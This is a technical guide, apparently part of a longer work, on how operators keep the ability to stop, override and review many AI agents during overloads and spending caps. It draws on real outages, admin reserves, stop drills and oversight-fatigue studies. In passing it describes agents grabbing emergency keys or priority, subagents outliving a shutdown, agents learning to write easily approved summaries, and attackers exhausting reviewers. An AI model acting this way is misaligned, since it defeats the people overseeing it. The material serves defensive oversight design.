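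HiveMind applies its limit on simultaneous requests to retries as well, so it doesn't depend on the delays alone. Agyemang and colleagues chose this design because agents that retry independently can set off the rate limit again. For override, the gateway should also hold the agents' retries until the operator releases them. Shepherd marks preempted calls with a special header, so a gateway can distinguish them from ordinary server errors, which may be worth retrying immediately.

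### Choosing between a reserve and preemption

Considering tokens alone, preemption often wastes far less than a permanent reserve. An unused reserve of 40,000 tokens a minute gives up 57.6 million tokens a day. Killing all twenty agents after each has used 45,000 tokens loses 900,000, so the company would have to do that more than 64 times a day to lose more tokens than the reserve does.

*Robust KV Cache Management for LLM Serving under Output Token Length Uncertainty* (2026) offers a way to compare the two costs. It concerns the memory an engine sets aside for each response, but the reasoning carries over. Let *cₚ* be the cost of each token the operator needs beyond the reserve, which the company has to obtain by preemption, and *c_w* the cost of each reserved token that goes unused. Their ratio is *ρ* = *cₚ* ÷ *c_w*. The total expected cost is lowest when the chance that the operator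 needs more than the reserve is

1 ÷ (1 + *ρ*)

If the loss per token from preemption is nine times the loss from idleness (a ratio, *ρ*, of 9), the reserve should be large enough to meet the operator's needs 90% of the time. An operator who uses a model in only 5% of the day's minutes needs nothing in the other 95%, so holding any reserve is worthwhile only if *ρ* is above 19. Killing an agent frees 10,000 tokens a minute and loses 45,000 in total, so *ρ* is 4.5 if the operator needs the capacity for one minute, and lower if the need lasts longer.

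The case for a reserve therefore rests on costs other than tokens. The most important is delay. If an agent may be damaging a customer's data, a minute's wait could cost far more than a day of idle capacity, and *ρ* should include that. A reserve is also the better choice in these situations:

- The agents spend much of their time on irreversible steps, so stopping them is slow or risky.
- Money is the tighter limit, so an unused rate reserve costs little, while repeating lost work costs real money.
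- The agents produce long replies that the gateway isn't allowed to interrupt.

Preemption is better than reserving slots when calls are short and easy to repeat. Reserving two slots takes 48 hours of slot time a day away from the agents. If an operator sends six requests an hour and each one instead cancels a 30-second call, the agents lose at most 72 minutes a day.

Most operators need both reserved capacity and preemption. A small reserve lets the operator inspect a suspicious agent without interrupting the other nineteen, and preemption frees capacity for a full review once the operator has decided to stop those agents.

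## Keeping an emergency way in when everything is full

A reserve works only while the program that enforces it can respond. The gateway in the running example has to accept a connection, read the request, recognise the operator's key and look up the limit before it can give the operator any of the 40,000 reserved tokens a minute. If runaway agents send it thousands of requests a second, it may run out of memory or network connections before it can check the key, leaving the operator unable to use the reserved tokens.

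The operator also needs emergency access, a way to reach and stop the agents that doesn't depend on the capacity those agents use. Two well-documented outages, at OpenAI and at Google, lasted much longer because engineers lacked fast access of this kind. Neither outage involved AI agents, but in both, automated software overloaded or disabled something the engineers needed for the repair.

### OpenAI's lockout in December 2024

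OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of Kubernetes clusters. Each cluster has a control plane, which takes commands from administrators, and a data plane, which does the work for customers. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) describes how, on 11 December, the company installed a new telemetry service, a program that collects measurements. The service made every machine in a cluster send resource-intensive requests to the control plane's API servers, and each request took more work to process in a larger cluster. If that work grew in proportion to the number of machines, a cluster ten times as large would have had a hundred times the load. OpenAI had tried the service on a test cluster and seen no problem.

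| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:51 p.m. | OpenAI starts applying the change to all clusters |
| 3:13 p.m. | Alerts reach the engineers |
| 3:16 p.m. | Customers begin to see problems, and the engineers identify the cause |
| 3:20 p.m. | The change has reached every cluster |
| 3:40 p.m. | The effect on customers peaks |
| 4:36 p.m. | The first cluster recovers |
| 7:38 p.m. | The last cluster recovers |

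The engineers knew the cause 80 minutes before the first cluster recovered. They had to remove the new service, but they couldn't get into the control plane because the API servers were overloaded. OpenAI wrote that remediation was "very slow because of the locked out effect." The engineers tried three measures at once. They shrank the clusters so that fewer machines sent requests, blocked network access to the administrative interface to stop new expensive requests, and gave the API servers more resources. Together these measures restored enough control to remove the service, though OpenAI doesn't say how much each one helped.

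OpenAI acknowledged that it had no way to guarantee access to the API servers under such load, and promised to build one. Engineers call this kind of emergency access "break-glass", after the pane over a fire alarm. The company also promised to release changes in stages, to run tests with deliberately bad changes, and to make customer services less dependent on the control plane.

An operator can block agents' network access with a firewall rule that drops their traffic before it reaches the gateway. The rule works even if the gateway is too busy to process anything. It has to leave the operator's own route open, so it is safer to write it in advance.

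### Google's congested network in June 2019

On 2 June 2019, Google's maintenance software stopped network control programs in several locations at once. Google Cloud (2019) blamed two misconfigurations and a bug. The network ran normally without those programs for several minutes, then lost routes between some locations. Treynor Sloss (2019) explained in *An update on Sunday's service disruption* that the affected regions had stopped using more than half of their network capacity.

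The outage began at 11:45 a.m. Pacific time, and Google's engineers received an alert two minutes later. They had found the cause by 1:01 p.m. and stopped the maintenance software. A new configuration began to roll out at 2:03, capacity started to return at 3:19, and full service resumed at 4:10.

The engineers' debugging tools had to compete with all the other traffic on the congested network. Google had backup plans for this, but they took time. Some engineers travelled to secure facilities built to survive disasters, and Google lowered the priority of less critical traffic. According to Treynor Sloss, the network was already dropping large, less urgent transfers to protect small, urgent ones. The congestion slowed the repair even though the priority system was working as designed.

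Better emergency access would have shortened only part of this outage. The starved tools mainly delayed the diagnosis, which took 76 minutes. The engineers then had to rebuild configuration data lost when the control programs stopped. An operator of agents could face the same rebuilding delay if the only copy of the agents' settings and saved work is on the machine that failed.

Google kept the maintenance software switched off until it had safeguards against stopping programs in several places at once. It planned to have the control programs save their configuration, which it expected to cut recovery time to about a tenth. It also planned to let the network run longer without those programs, and promised to review its emergency tools and test them against this kind of network failure.

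Google's virtual machines in its Northern Virginia and Los Angeles regions were inaccessible throughout the incident. An operator with agents in one region and an emergency machine in the other would have lost access to both, despite the 3,700 kilometres between them. An emergency machine at another hosting company or in the operator's office would have been a better choice.

### What the emergency route must not share

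Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, secures its own infrastructure with its own products, so a failure across its network could disable the tools for repairing it. After two global outages in late 2025, the company set out to remove what it called "circular dependencies". Cloudflare's *Code Orange* reports that the company audited the tools it needs to see, debug and change its systems, and built backup ways to authorize staff for 18 key services. Its earlier emergency routes were open to only a handful of people and reached few tools.

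An operator can carry out a small version of the same audit by writing down everything that the ordinary way of stopping the agents depends on, and finding a substitute for each item. In the running example, the list might look like this:

| Dependency | Ordinary route | Emergency route |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | The company's single sign-on | A separate key, with a copy kept offline |
| Account | The AI account that the agents use | The server's own login and the hosting company's account |
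| Network | The office network, through the gateway | A phone's mobile connection, straight to the server |
| Machine | The server where the agents run | The operator's laptop |
| Model | An agent that reads a typed correction | None, because a script runs fixed commands |

Single sign-on is easy to overlook because people use it constantly and it rarely fails. Google's book chapter on designing systems for recovery warns that emergency credentials can't depend on it unless the company has a simpler replacement with few dependencies. The chapter gives similar advice about the responders' chat service. If the operator needs a colleague's approval to switch off a server, they must be able to phone each other when the office chat is down.

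The emergency instructions also need a copy outside the system, and a printed page is enough. An operator who normally asks a model for the right command can't do so once the monthly cap is reached, and may not remember a command they last used months ago.

Keeping an emergency way in takes fewer resources than holding a reserve, because it uses no tokens. Emergency access is the first step in Google Cloud's guidance on keeping access during outages.

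### How older systems keep room for an administrator

Database and operating-system developers faced this problem long before AI agents. Most of their designs reserve a small share of a resource, while Kubernetes lets some requests bypass the limit.

| System | What it keeps | Type | Who can use it by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 3 of typically 100 connections | Share | Superusers |
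| SQL Server | One connection with limited resources | Share | System administrators working on the server itself |
| Linux | 0.05 seconds of processor time in each second | Share | Every task that isn't real-time |
| Kubernetes | Immediate start for any number of requests | Bypass | Members of one privileged group |

#### PostgreSQL's reserved connections

Suppose twenty agents each try to open five connections to PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database. With the default settings, the database accepts 97 and refuses the other three, but the operator can still log in as a superuser, an account with unrestricted rights, and end some of the agents' sessions.

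PostgreSQL's *Connections and Authentication* describes a second reserve, for accounts that hold a particular role but are not superusers. It is zero by default. If an administrator sets it to five, ordinary accounts can open 92 connections, the next five are for accounts with that role, and the last three remain for superusers. An operator's monitoring tool could use those five connections without superuser rights. Both reserves can change only when the server starts, so an administrator cannot add one after connections run out without restarting it.

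The reserve fails if the agents are superusers too. In the mailing-list thread *superuser_reserved_connections and max_connections*, an administrator reported frequent errors about reaching the connection limit and had noticed that every database user was a superuser. Any of them could therefore use the three connections reserved by default. The same thing happens if a developer gives the agents an administrator's password to save time.

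#### SQL Server's single connection

Microsoft's SQL Server keeps one dedicated administrator connection for when ordinary connections fail. *Diagnostic connection for database administrators* explains that only one is allowed so that resources for it are guaranteed. It is meant for inspecting and ending running work. It can't run work in parallel, so it can't run backup or restore commands, and Microsoft advises against heavy queries that might make the server's problems worse.

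This is a sensible model for a stop tool, which should do little and need little. But the defaults can surprise an administrator who first tries the connection in an emergency:

- The server accepts it only from the same machine, unless someone has allowed remote use.
- On clusters it is off. If the server has stopped responding and nobody turned it on beforehand, a restart may be the only way to use it.
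- If a colleague already has the connection open, the server refuses a second one.
- In Azure SQL Database, Microsoft's hosted version, a background process usually occupies it and customers can't use it.

Even after connecting successfully, an operator may be unable to end a session. Microsoft warns that the command to do so can fail, and that restarting the server may then be the only option.

#### Linux's share for ordinary tasks

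Linux lets some programs run as real-time tasks, which take precedence over ordinary ones. The Linux Foundation's *Scheduling* describes how a real-time program with the highest priority can take all the processor's time if it gets stuck in an endless loop, and no other task can interrupt it. An administrator might not be able to type the command that would end it.

By default, real-time tasks can run for only 0.95 seconds of each second. According to the Linux kernel's *Real-Time group scheduling*, the remaining 0.05 seconds is meant to "leave a little time to recover" the machine. If real-time tasks used their full share of a single processor, an ordinary command that needs one second of processor time would take about twenty seconds, and longer if other ordinary tasks were using the same 5%.

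An administrator can remove the limit with one setting. If the current kernel is built without an optional feature for grouping real-time tasks, that setting only controls which tasks with declared deadlines the kernel accepts, and a separate mechanism called the fair server protects ordinary tasks. An administrator who relies on the 5% should check the fair server's actual share on the machine.

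Agents' commands are usually ordinary tasks, so this protection doesn't separate them from the operator's login. If twenty agents start heavy test runs on one server, the operator's commands compete with all of them. The company itself has to cap the agents' processor time and memory, for instance by running the agents in a container with fixed limits.

#### Kubernetes' exempt level

Requests in the exempt level skip Kubernetes' system of priority levels and borrowed seats. The API server starts them immediately, no matter how many there are or how busy the other levels are. By default, only requests from members of the `system:masters` group are exempt. According to the Kubernetes project, the exemption also protects against a mistake in the limits themselves, which could otherwise lock everyone out, including the person who would fix it. A fixed share can't offer that protection, because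 the same mistake could set the share to zero.

But an exempt request still needs memory and processor time. If other requests have used these up, the server may be unable to answer the exempt request even though it starts it immediately. OpenAI doesn't mention whether its engineers had exempt credentials in 2024. If they did, the credentials evidently weren't enough. The workarounds that helped all reduced the load or added capacity.

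The priority system also exempts some kinds of request, such as running a command remotely or following a log as it grows, regardless of who sends them. An operator without privileged access may therefore be able to inspect an agent while other requests are waiting. But an agent with permission to make these requests can also start any number of them.

### The case against a bypass

An emergency bypass without a limit can itself cause an overload. Kubernetes doesn't limit exempt requests, so an operator's script with a bug could flood the server by sending them in a loop. The Kubernetes documentation includes a related warning about health checks, the short requests that test whether a server is working. An administrator can exempt them so that other traffic doesn't crowd them out, but then anyone who can reach the server can send as many as they like.

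Misuse is the more serious concern. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* advises against adding users to `system:masters`, because its members bypass every permission check and an administrator can't withdraw their rights by editing permissions. An agent that found a credential for this group could delete the operator's tools and flood the server with requests, which would get the highest priority.

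Kubernetes' developers have reduced this risk, but the change can leave administrators waiting in an emergency. raesene (2024) noticed in *When is admin not admin* that kubeadm, a tool for setting up clusters, now creates two administrator files. The everyday file, `admin.conf`, gives full but revocable rights. The other, `super-admin.conf`, still belongs to `system:masters`. Since the default exemption covers only that group, an administrator using `admin.conf` has full permissions but waits in the same priority level as ordinary users. On the 245-seat server described earlier, that level is guaranteed ten seats. During an overload, the administrator needs `super-admin.conf` and so needs to know where it is.

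#### Making the emergency key safer

The best protection is to give the emergency key very little power. If a stolen key can only stop agents, the thief can interrupt work but can't read customer data or delete a database. It therefore makes sense to have one key for stopping agents that is easy to reach and another for repairs that is harder to get.

Providers don't always offer a key that narrow. Anthropic's *Administration API* shows that an administrator key can switch off an agent's key but can also remove people from a workspace. A company can limit this by putting the administrator key inside a small program, on a separate machine, that offers only one action, switching off the keys on a fixed list. Permissions can also be broader than they look. In Kubernetes, a permission that appears to allow only reading through a machine's proxy lets its holder run commands in every container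 group on that machine, and these commands don't appear in the audit log.

Logging helps catch misuse afterwards. Google's staff have no permanent access to its live services, according to Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services*. They request temporary access for a stated reason, and Google audits the requests periodically. For its most basic services, a security team reviews every grant. An operator's stop key shouldn't wait for approval, but each use can notify a second person. If the logging system is down, the stop should still go ahead, because an unrecorded stop does less harm than agents that nobody can stop.

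Expiry is harder to get right. A key that lasts an hour is of little use to a thief, but Google's recovery chapter calls short-lived credentials "a time bomb" if an outage outlasts them. On the day of OpenAI's outage, an eight-hour key issued at 9 a.m. would have expired at 5 p.m., more than two and a half hours before the last cluster recovered. Google recommends that keys last longer than any expected outage, despite the added security risk. If keys are issued on a fixed schedule, an outage may still begin just before one expires, but overlapping their lifetimes solves this. If each key lasts two weeks and the operator gets a new one every week, the newest key always has at least a week left.

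The agents must not be able to read the emergency key, and removing it from their instructions isn't enough. In Kubernetes, anyone allowed to start programs in a namespace (a section of a cluster) can in effect read the secrets stored there. Anyone allowed to list the secrets can also see their contents. So an agent that can start its own helpers in the same namespace as the key can read it. The key should be kept outside the cluster, on a machine the agents can't log in to.

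### Stopping the agents after the money has run out

Suppose it is shortly after 10 a.m. on the second of the month, and the twenty agents have spent the last of the $1,000. A script that one of them started earlier is still deleting old customer files. The other agents' programs keep retrying their failed model calls.

The operator might want to raise the spending cap first, to get a working model. That would make things worse. The agents' retries would start to succeed, and all twenty would go back to work at $40 an hour, including the one whose script is deleting files. The operator should stop the agents before buying any more capacity:

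1. **Connect directly.** Using a laptop and a phone's mobile connection, log in to the agents' server with the emergency key. This avoids the office network, single sign-on and the gateway.
2. **Run the stop script.** The script turns off the service that restarts the agents, then kills the agents' processes and every command they have started. In the other order, the service might restart an agent before the script finishes.
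3. **Switch off the server if the login fails.** After a minute without a response, use the hosting company's management page, which has its own account. This loses unsaved work and may leave files half written, but the deletion stops.
4. **Deactivate the agents' key with the AI provider.** Any agent that is still running elsewhere then can't resume when money becomes available.
5. **Close the agents' database sessions.** Use one of the reserved connections if the others are full, and block the agents' database accounts so that they can't reconnect.
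6. **Check that everything has stopped.** Look for remaining processes, active keys and open sessions, including those of subagents.
7. **Restore access to a model.** Raise the cap or use a second account, and begin the review with the operator's own key.

The first six steps need no tokens. In the fourth, the operator uses the administrative call described in Anthropic's *Update API Key* to set a key's status to active, inactive or archived. The call doesn't involve a model, so a spent cap shouldn't block it. Similarly, Anthropic's edition of Claude for governments lets users whose allowance has run out sign in and browse the portal, though they can't send messages. That is a different product, so a company should spend a small test account down to its limit and check that key management still works.

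Setting a key to inactive is better than archiving its workspace. Anthropic's *Workspaces* warns that archiving immediately revokes every key in the workspace and can't be undone. That includes the operator's key if it is in the same workspace. Archiving the Claude Code workspace also prevents members of the organisation from signing in to Claude Code through console billing, which the operator may need for the repair.

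The call has to come from a machine that is allowed to make it. The Python version of Anthropic's *Update API Key* lists an error for requests from a Claude sandbox (a closed environment for running programs) with restricted network access. This helps keep an agent inside the sandbox from reactivating its own key, but it would also block an operator who had stored the stop script there.

For the fourth step, a gateway needs two provider keys, one for the agents' requests and one for the operator's. The operator can then switch off the agents' key and still use the gateway for the review.

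## Measuring whether the operator can intervene in time

An operator can have reserved compute, a priority class and an emergency key and still intervene too late. To check for this, a company has to measure the time from when an agent starts doing harm to when the harm stops. This time has five parts: noticing the problem, understanding it, waiting for capacity, delivering the override, and waiting for it to take effect.

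### Two ways to stop the same agent

Suppose an agent in the running example starts a background script that deletes one file a second, then begins a long test run. After 60 seconds, the operator receives an alert identifying the script and doesn't need to investigate further. The operator can either message the agent to end the script or press a stop button that kills the agent and every command it has started.

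| Part | Message | Direct stop |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Understanding | 0 | 0 |
| Delivery | 120 seconds, until the test run ends | 0 |
| Waiting for capacity | 28 seconds | None needed |
| Taking effect | Not counted | 5 seconds |
| Total | 208 seconds | 65 seconds |

The 28 seconds is the operator's average wait in the single-server queue with strict priority. The total for the message is a low estimate because it counts only the time until the model starts reading. The model then needs about half a minute to reply, and it may not comply with the message.

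A typed correction may also lose the operator's priority, because it reaches the model inside the agent's next call, which carries the agent's key. A gateway that assigns priority by key puts that call in the agents' queue, where the average wait is 352 seconds, and the message then takes 532 seconds, or nearly nine minutes. A company that relies on typed corrections should have its gateway raise the priority of the calls that carry them. The operator's tool should identify those calls to the gateway, because an agent that could mark its own calls could claim the priority at any time.

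With a vaguer alert, the operator needs more time to understand the problem. Suppose the alert shows only that files are disappearing, and the operator has a model check the latest entries in all twenty logs, which takes four minutes at the reserved rate. The direct stop then comes after 305 seconds. It would come after 65 seconds if the operator stopped all twenty agents before checking the logs.

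How much a delay matters depends on what the agent is doing:

| The agent | Harm after 208 seconds | Harm after 65 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Has a script deleting one file a second | 208 files | 65 files |
| Spends $833 a minute, like the accounting agent | About $2,900 | About $900 |
| Has paid the wrong person | The whole payment | The whole payment |
| Is writing tests in the wrong folder | Over three minutes of misplaced work | About a minute of misplaced work, plus whatever the stop loses |

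No override is fast enough for the payment, so a program has to hold payments until someone approves them. When harm builds up over time, the time available to intervene is the loss the company can accept divided by the rate of harm. If backups make it acceptable to lose 100 files, and one file is lost per second, the operator has 100 seconds, which is enough for the direct stop but not for the message. For the misplaced tests, the message is better because it keeps the agent's work.

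A company can also use these figures to decide what to improve. Unlimited capacity would shorten the message's total time of 208 seconds by only 28 seconds. Halving the time to notice would cut the direct stop from 65 seconds to 35.

A company is likely to underestimate how long operators take to notice a problem. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, studied people who each supervised four simulated drones. They divided a drone's wait for help into the time until the operator realises there is a problem, the time spent queueing behind other drones, and the time the operator takes to deal with it. Operators' failure to notice problems was the main source of delay. This failure can last from seconds to minutes, and either boredom or overload can cause it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and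 Control* (2026) cites a 1995 study that similarly found that people who only monitor an automated system detect failures later and then need time to work out what state the system is in.

### A drill with the limit full

A company can measure most of these times in a drill:

1. **Fill the limit.** Run enough agents on harmless tasks that the provider or the gateway starts refusing requests, and keep them running. In the running example, ten minutes at the full rate costs less than $7.
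2. **Plant a fault.** Have one agent start a background script that writes the time to a file every second. Don't tell the operator when this will happen.
3. **Perform every override on the list.** Start a new copy of the script for each one, and use the phone or laptop that the operator would have at home. The last time in the file shows when the script stopped, which may be later than the stop tool reports.
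4. **Look for survivors.** Count the agents, subagents and commands still running after each stop.
5. **Record the results.** For each override, write down the slowest time for each part, every refusal, the work the agents lost, and how long they took to return to normal speed.

The fourth step catches a fault described in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government. If a company shuts down a lead agent without passing the signal on to its subagents, they can keep running with nobody watching them. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown spread to every subagent and that each agent have a time limit after which it stops by itself.

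When the provider or gateway refuses a request, the record should show which limit was reached. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where errors enter long tasks, proposes a similar measurement, the first resource an agent exhausts. An operator who expected to reach the tokens-per-minute limit first may find that slots or database connections ran out before it.

#### How many attempts to make

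The average wait doesn't show how often the operator would wait too long in an emergency. In the single-server queue, about 13% of the operator's requests wait more than a minute even with priority. A drill with one attempt would usually miss these long waits, but a drill with twenty attempts at well-separated times has a 94% chance of including at least one.

Twenty successes in a row don't prove that an override is reliable. If it fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *n* = 20, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 14%, so at the usual 95% confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%. Sixty successes without a failure lower that limit to about 5%. Killing a test process sixty times is easy to automate. Sixty full log reviews would cost over $400 at the running example's prices, so the company may have to run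 fewer of them and accept more uncertainty.

#### Repeating the drill under worse conditions

The company should then repeat the drill with the money spent and with the gateway misconfigured. The money can run out in two ways. The agents can reach their own ceiling, which should leave the operator's $150 usable, or the whole $1,000 can be spent. A test account with a cap of a few dollars is enough to try both.

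To test the misconfigured gateway, someone can misspell a priority class in a test copy's settings. Shepherd, for example, then starts without its scheduler. The table shows the results to expect if nothing else is wrong.

| Override | Rate limit full | Whole cap spent | Gateway without priorities or a reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the process | Works | Works | Works |
| Deactivate the agents' key | Works | Works | Works |
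| Pause the queue of new jobs | Works | Works | Works |
| Send a correction | Works after a wait | Fails | Works after a longer wait |
| Review or repair with a model | Works within the reserve | Fails without a second account | Very slow, or refused |

Any other result points to a dependency that the company hasn't listed. For example, if killing a process fails when the cap has been reached, the stop script probably calls a model.

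Reid and colleagues also recommend deliberately causing faults in a test system, for instance by making a subagent unavailable, delaying replies or corrupting the results one agent passes to another. The company then observes whether the system contains the fault, makes it worse or recovers. This produces more realistic emergencies than a script that records the time, but the company has to know exactly when each fault began to measure how long the operator took to notice it.

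The company needs a separate test of whether operators understand what the agents did. Reid and colleagues suggest giving reviewers the records of completed jobs and asking what happened, why, and where someone could have intervened. The company can measure how accurate the answers are and how long they took, and note which handoffs between agents the reviewers missed. It can also record how confident the reviewers were, because an operator who is confident but wrong may stop the wrong agent.

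### Checking that priority has an effect

A drill may show that the operator's requests are slow without showing why. A company that uses priority classes can test them separately. NVIDIA's *Priority Scheduling* gives a procedure for Dynamo, its system for serving models, and most of it would work for other gateways:

1. Use a test program that can set a different priority on each request. Some older programs can set only one priority for the whole run.
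2. Send the same number of requests at each priority level.
3. Keep everything else the same: the model, the length of the input and output, whether replies arrive as a stream, and the route to the server.
4. Send enough traffic that requests have to wait, and confirm from Dynamo's own count of waiting requests that the queue was not empty during the measurement.
5. Compare how long requests at each level wait for the first token of their reply. The higher priority should be faster.

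The fourth step is easy to skip, but without a queue the test shows nothing.

If the queue was full and high- and low-priority requests still waited equally long, the priority label may have been lost. NVIDIA advises checking whether a gateway in front of Dynamo preserves the priority field, and whether the serving engine's own priority setting is turned on. If low-priority requests are faster, some program has probably reversed the priority numbers, because vLLM orders priorities the opposite way from Dynamo. Dynamo already converts the numbers, so a developer who also converts them puts the operator's requests last.

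Sending equal numbers of requests at each priority level makes the comparison clean, but an operator among twenty agents sends far fewer requests than they do and so waits less. Once the company has confirmed that priority works, it should repeat the test with one or two operator requests among many from agents. Neither test measures the effect of reserved capacity.

### The operator's attention as a second limit

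Reserving enough compute doesn't help if the operator is too busy to use it. Suppose each of the twenty agents asks for approval every ten minutes, and each decision takes 45 seconds. The agents send two requests a minute, so the operator gets 90 seconds of work every minute.

If the agents keep working and sending requests while earlier ones wait, the backlog grows without limit. After an hour, the agents have sent 120 requests and the operator has decided 80, so a new request must wait half an hour for the 40 ahead of it.

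If each agent stops until the operator answers its request, the delay can't keep growing, because a waiting agent sends no new requests. At 80 decisions an hour, the operator answers each agent once every 15 minutes. The agent works for ten of those minutes and waits for the other five, so the company loses a third of its agents' time. Whether or not the agents wait, the operator has no free time, so a serious alert should interrupt the approvals, just as the operator's own requests go ahead of the agents' at the gateway.

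*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models many agents sharing one person who is available only some of the time. After asking a question, an agent can work on other parts of its task or search existing records for the answer, and it withdraws the question if it finds one. A central controller decides which questions to send and which one the person answers next. This wastes less of the agents' time, but it reduces the operator's work only when an agent withdraws a question. It suits requests for missing information, such as which supplier to use, better than requests for permission, such as to delete a database, because agents should not rely on old records for permission.

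#### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers in robotics have a simple estimate called fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, base it on two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person needs to get it working well again. Then

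fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If each agent works for 600 seconds and then needs a 45-second decision, the fan-out, or number of agents one operator can handle, is 600 ÷ 45 + 1, or about 14. With more than 14 agents, some are always waiting for a decision.

That is an upper limit because it assumes the operator is never late, tired or distracted. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance got much worse once people were busy more than 70% of the time. Each agent takes 45 seconds of every 645, or 7% of the operator's time, so ten agents would keep the operator busy about 70% of the time.

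Cummings and Mitchell also add waiting time to the interaction time in the formula. If the operator takes an average of 30 seconds to notice each request, the estimate falls to 600 ÷ 75 + 1, or 9 agents. In their drone simulation, including these delays lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%. Even when the drones were automated enough that the operator handled only exceptions, it fell by 36%. These percentages come from one simulated military task with four drones, so a company should measure its own delays.

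Olsen and Goodrich suggest measuring fan-out by giving a person more robots than they can manage and counting how many are working well at any moment. A company could run a similar test with agents and count how many are waiting for a decision. Olsen and Goodrich warn that a longer neglect time can be misleading, because slowing a robot down also lets its operator ignore it for longer. Similarly, an agent may ask less often because it is slow, or because it guesses when it should ask.

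Agents that perform about equally well alone can need very different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. If a group of agents completes 120 tasks an hour and each review takes 45 seconds, the operator would spend about 35 minutes of each hour on reviews with the first system and 27 with the second. A company choosing between agents could therefore save more of the operator's time by comparing their review needs than their accuracy.

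### Whether fewer approvals are safer

The arithmetic so far assumes that the operator reads every request with equal care. Three works from 2026 argue that people don't, and that asking them to approve more actions can make a system less safe.

Reid and colleagues use the term oversight saturation for what happens when agents act faster than people can review. Reviewers start trusting the output and approving requests by reflex, and over time may lose the skill to judge them. This can happen long before any visible failure. Reid and colleagues base this on earlier research and present no new measurements. Their main remedy is a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system slows down, pauses less important agents or brings in more reviewers. In the running example, a gateway could enforce that limit much as it enforces a token limit, by pausing agents when approval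 requests arrive faster than the operator can handle them.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is for the rare case that needs intervention. They cite studies in which experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its stated plan, or that code was correct because it passed its tests. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which agents trained on approvals from tired reviewers learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve.

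This position paper reports no experiment of its own, and many of the studies it draws on concern essay writing, medical alerts or older automation. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a search result is much easier than following a long plan while an agent carries it out. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how quickly someone who supervises agents every day would lose skill.

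Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns the argument into numbers. Turan labeled 125 actions by a coding agent as safe, in need of approval, or forbidden. A program gave each action a risk score and sent those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer, who was perfect for the first *C* reviews and then became less reliable. At review number *l*, the chance of a correct decision was

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *l* − *C*))

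With *C* = 25, the reviewer is right 60% of the time at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onward. At 80 decisions an hour, the operator in the running example would reach the 65th after 49 minutes.

| Reviews before fatigue | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed when the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
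| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the program sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions tired the reviewer enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time. When it sent 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions.

As Turan acknowledges, the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, and no people took part. The 64% also isn't a useful target, because two-thirds of the test actions needed approval or a block. That proportion is far higher than in ordinary work, where the safest share would probably be lower than 64%.

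In August 2026 Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. According to the blog Hyrax, Anthropic also tested people on dangerous commands, and they blocked 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), while an automated classifier blocked 89%. The share people blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

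The company had an interest in the comparison, since it was explaining why it had made automated review the default. If the numbers are right, fatigue is only part of the problem, and asking people less often wouldn't be enough to fix it. Turan's reviewer starts out perfect, but the people in this comparison missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early on.

What the operator has to review may matter more than how often they have to review. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual prompts. People often reject a plan because it isn't what they wanted rather than because it is dangerous, but they seem to read it.

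In the running example, suppose a program allows reversible actions inside an agent's own folder and blocks a short list of forbidden ones. The operator then approves only each agent's plan and its irreversible steps, about one request per agent per hour. At two minutes each, these requests take 40 minutes an hour, or 67% of the operator's time. That is below the 70% level, and the operator has nearly three times as long for each decision as before. Mitchell and colleagues similarly suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and show all its changes together, provided the unit contains nothing irreversible.

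When people approve fewer actions, the automatic rules will sometimes allow something harmful that a careful person would have caught. Reid and colleagues also advise leaving some decisions to people even when a program could make them, so that operators keep their skills. If the automated reviewer is a model, its calls may count toward the limit the agents share. In that case, the company has to reserve capacity for the reviewer too, or decide whether the agents should stop when it can't run.

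### Signs of a failing arrangement

Between drills, a company can look for signs that an override would fail. Several of the signs in the table come from Reid and colleagues or from Mitchell and colleagues.

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The operator's test requests slow down when agents are busy | The reserve or the priority isn't working |
| Requests from agents appear in the operator's class | An agent has the operator's key, or a setting is wrong |
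| The gateway's total differs from the provider's bill | Some agents bypass the gateway, or it is miscounting |
| Processes remain after a stop | The stop doesn't reach subagents or background commands |
| The oldest unanswered approval gets older during the day | The agents ask for more than the operator can handle |
| Reviews of long plans take no longer than reviews of short ones | The operator is approving by habit |
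| The operator rejects less over time and stops asking for details | The agents have improved, or the operator has stopped checking |
| The operator approves errors that the company planted | The operator is tired, rushed or unfamiliar with the work |

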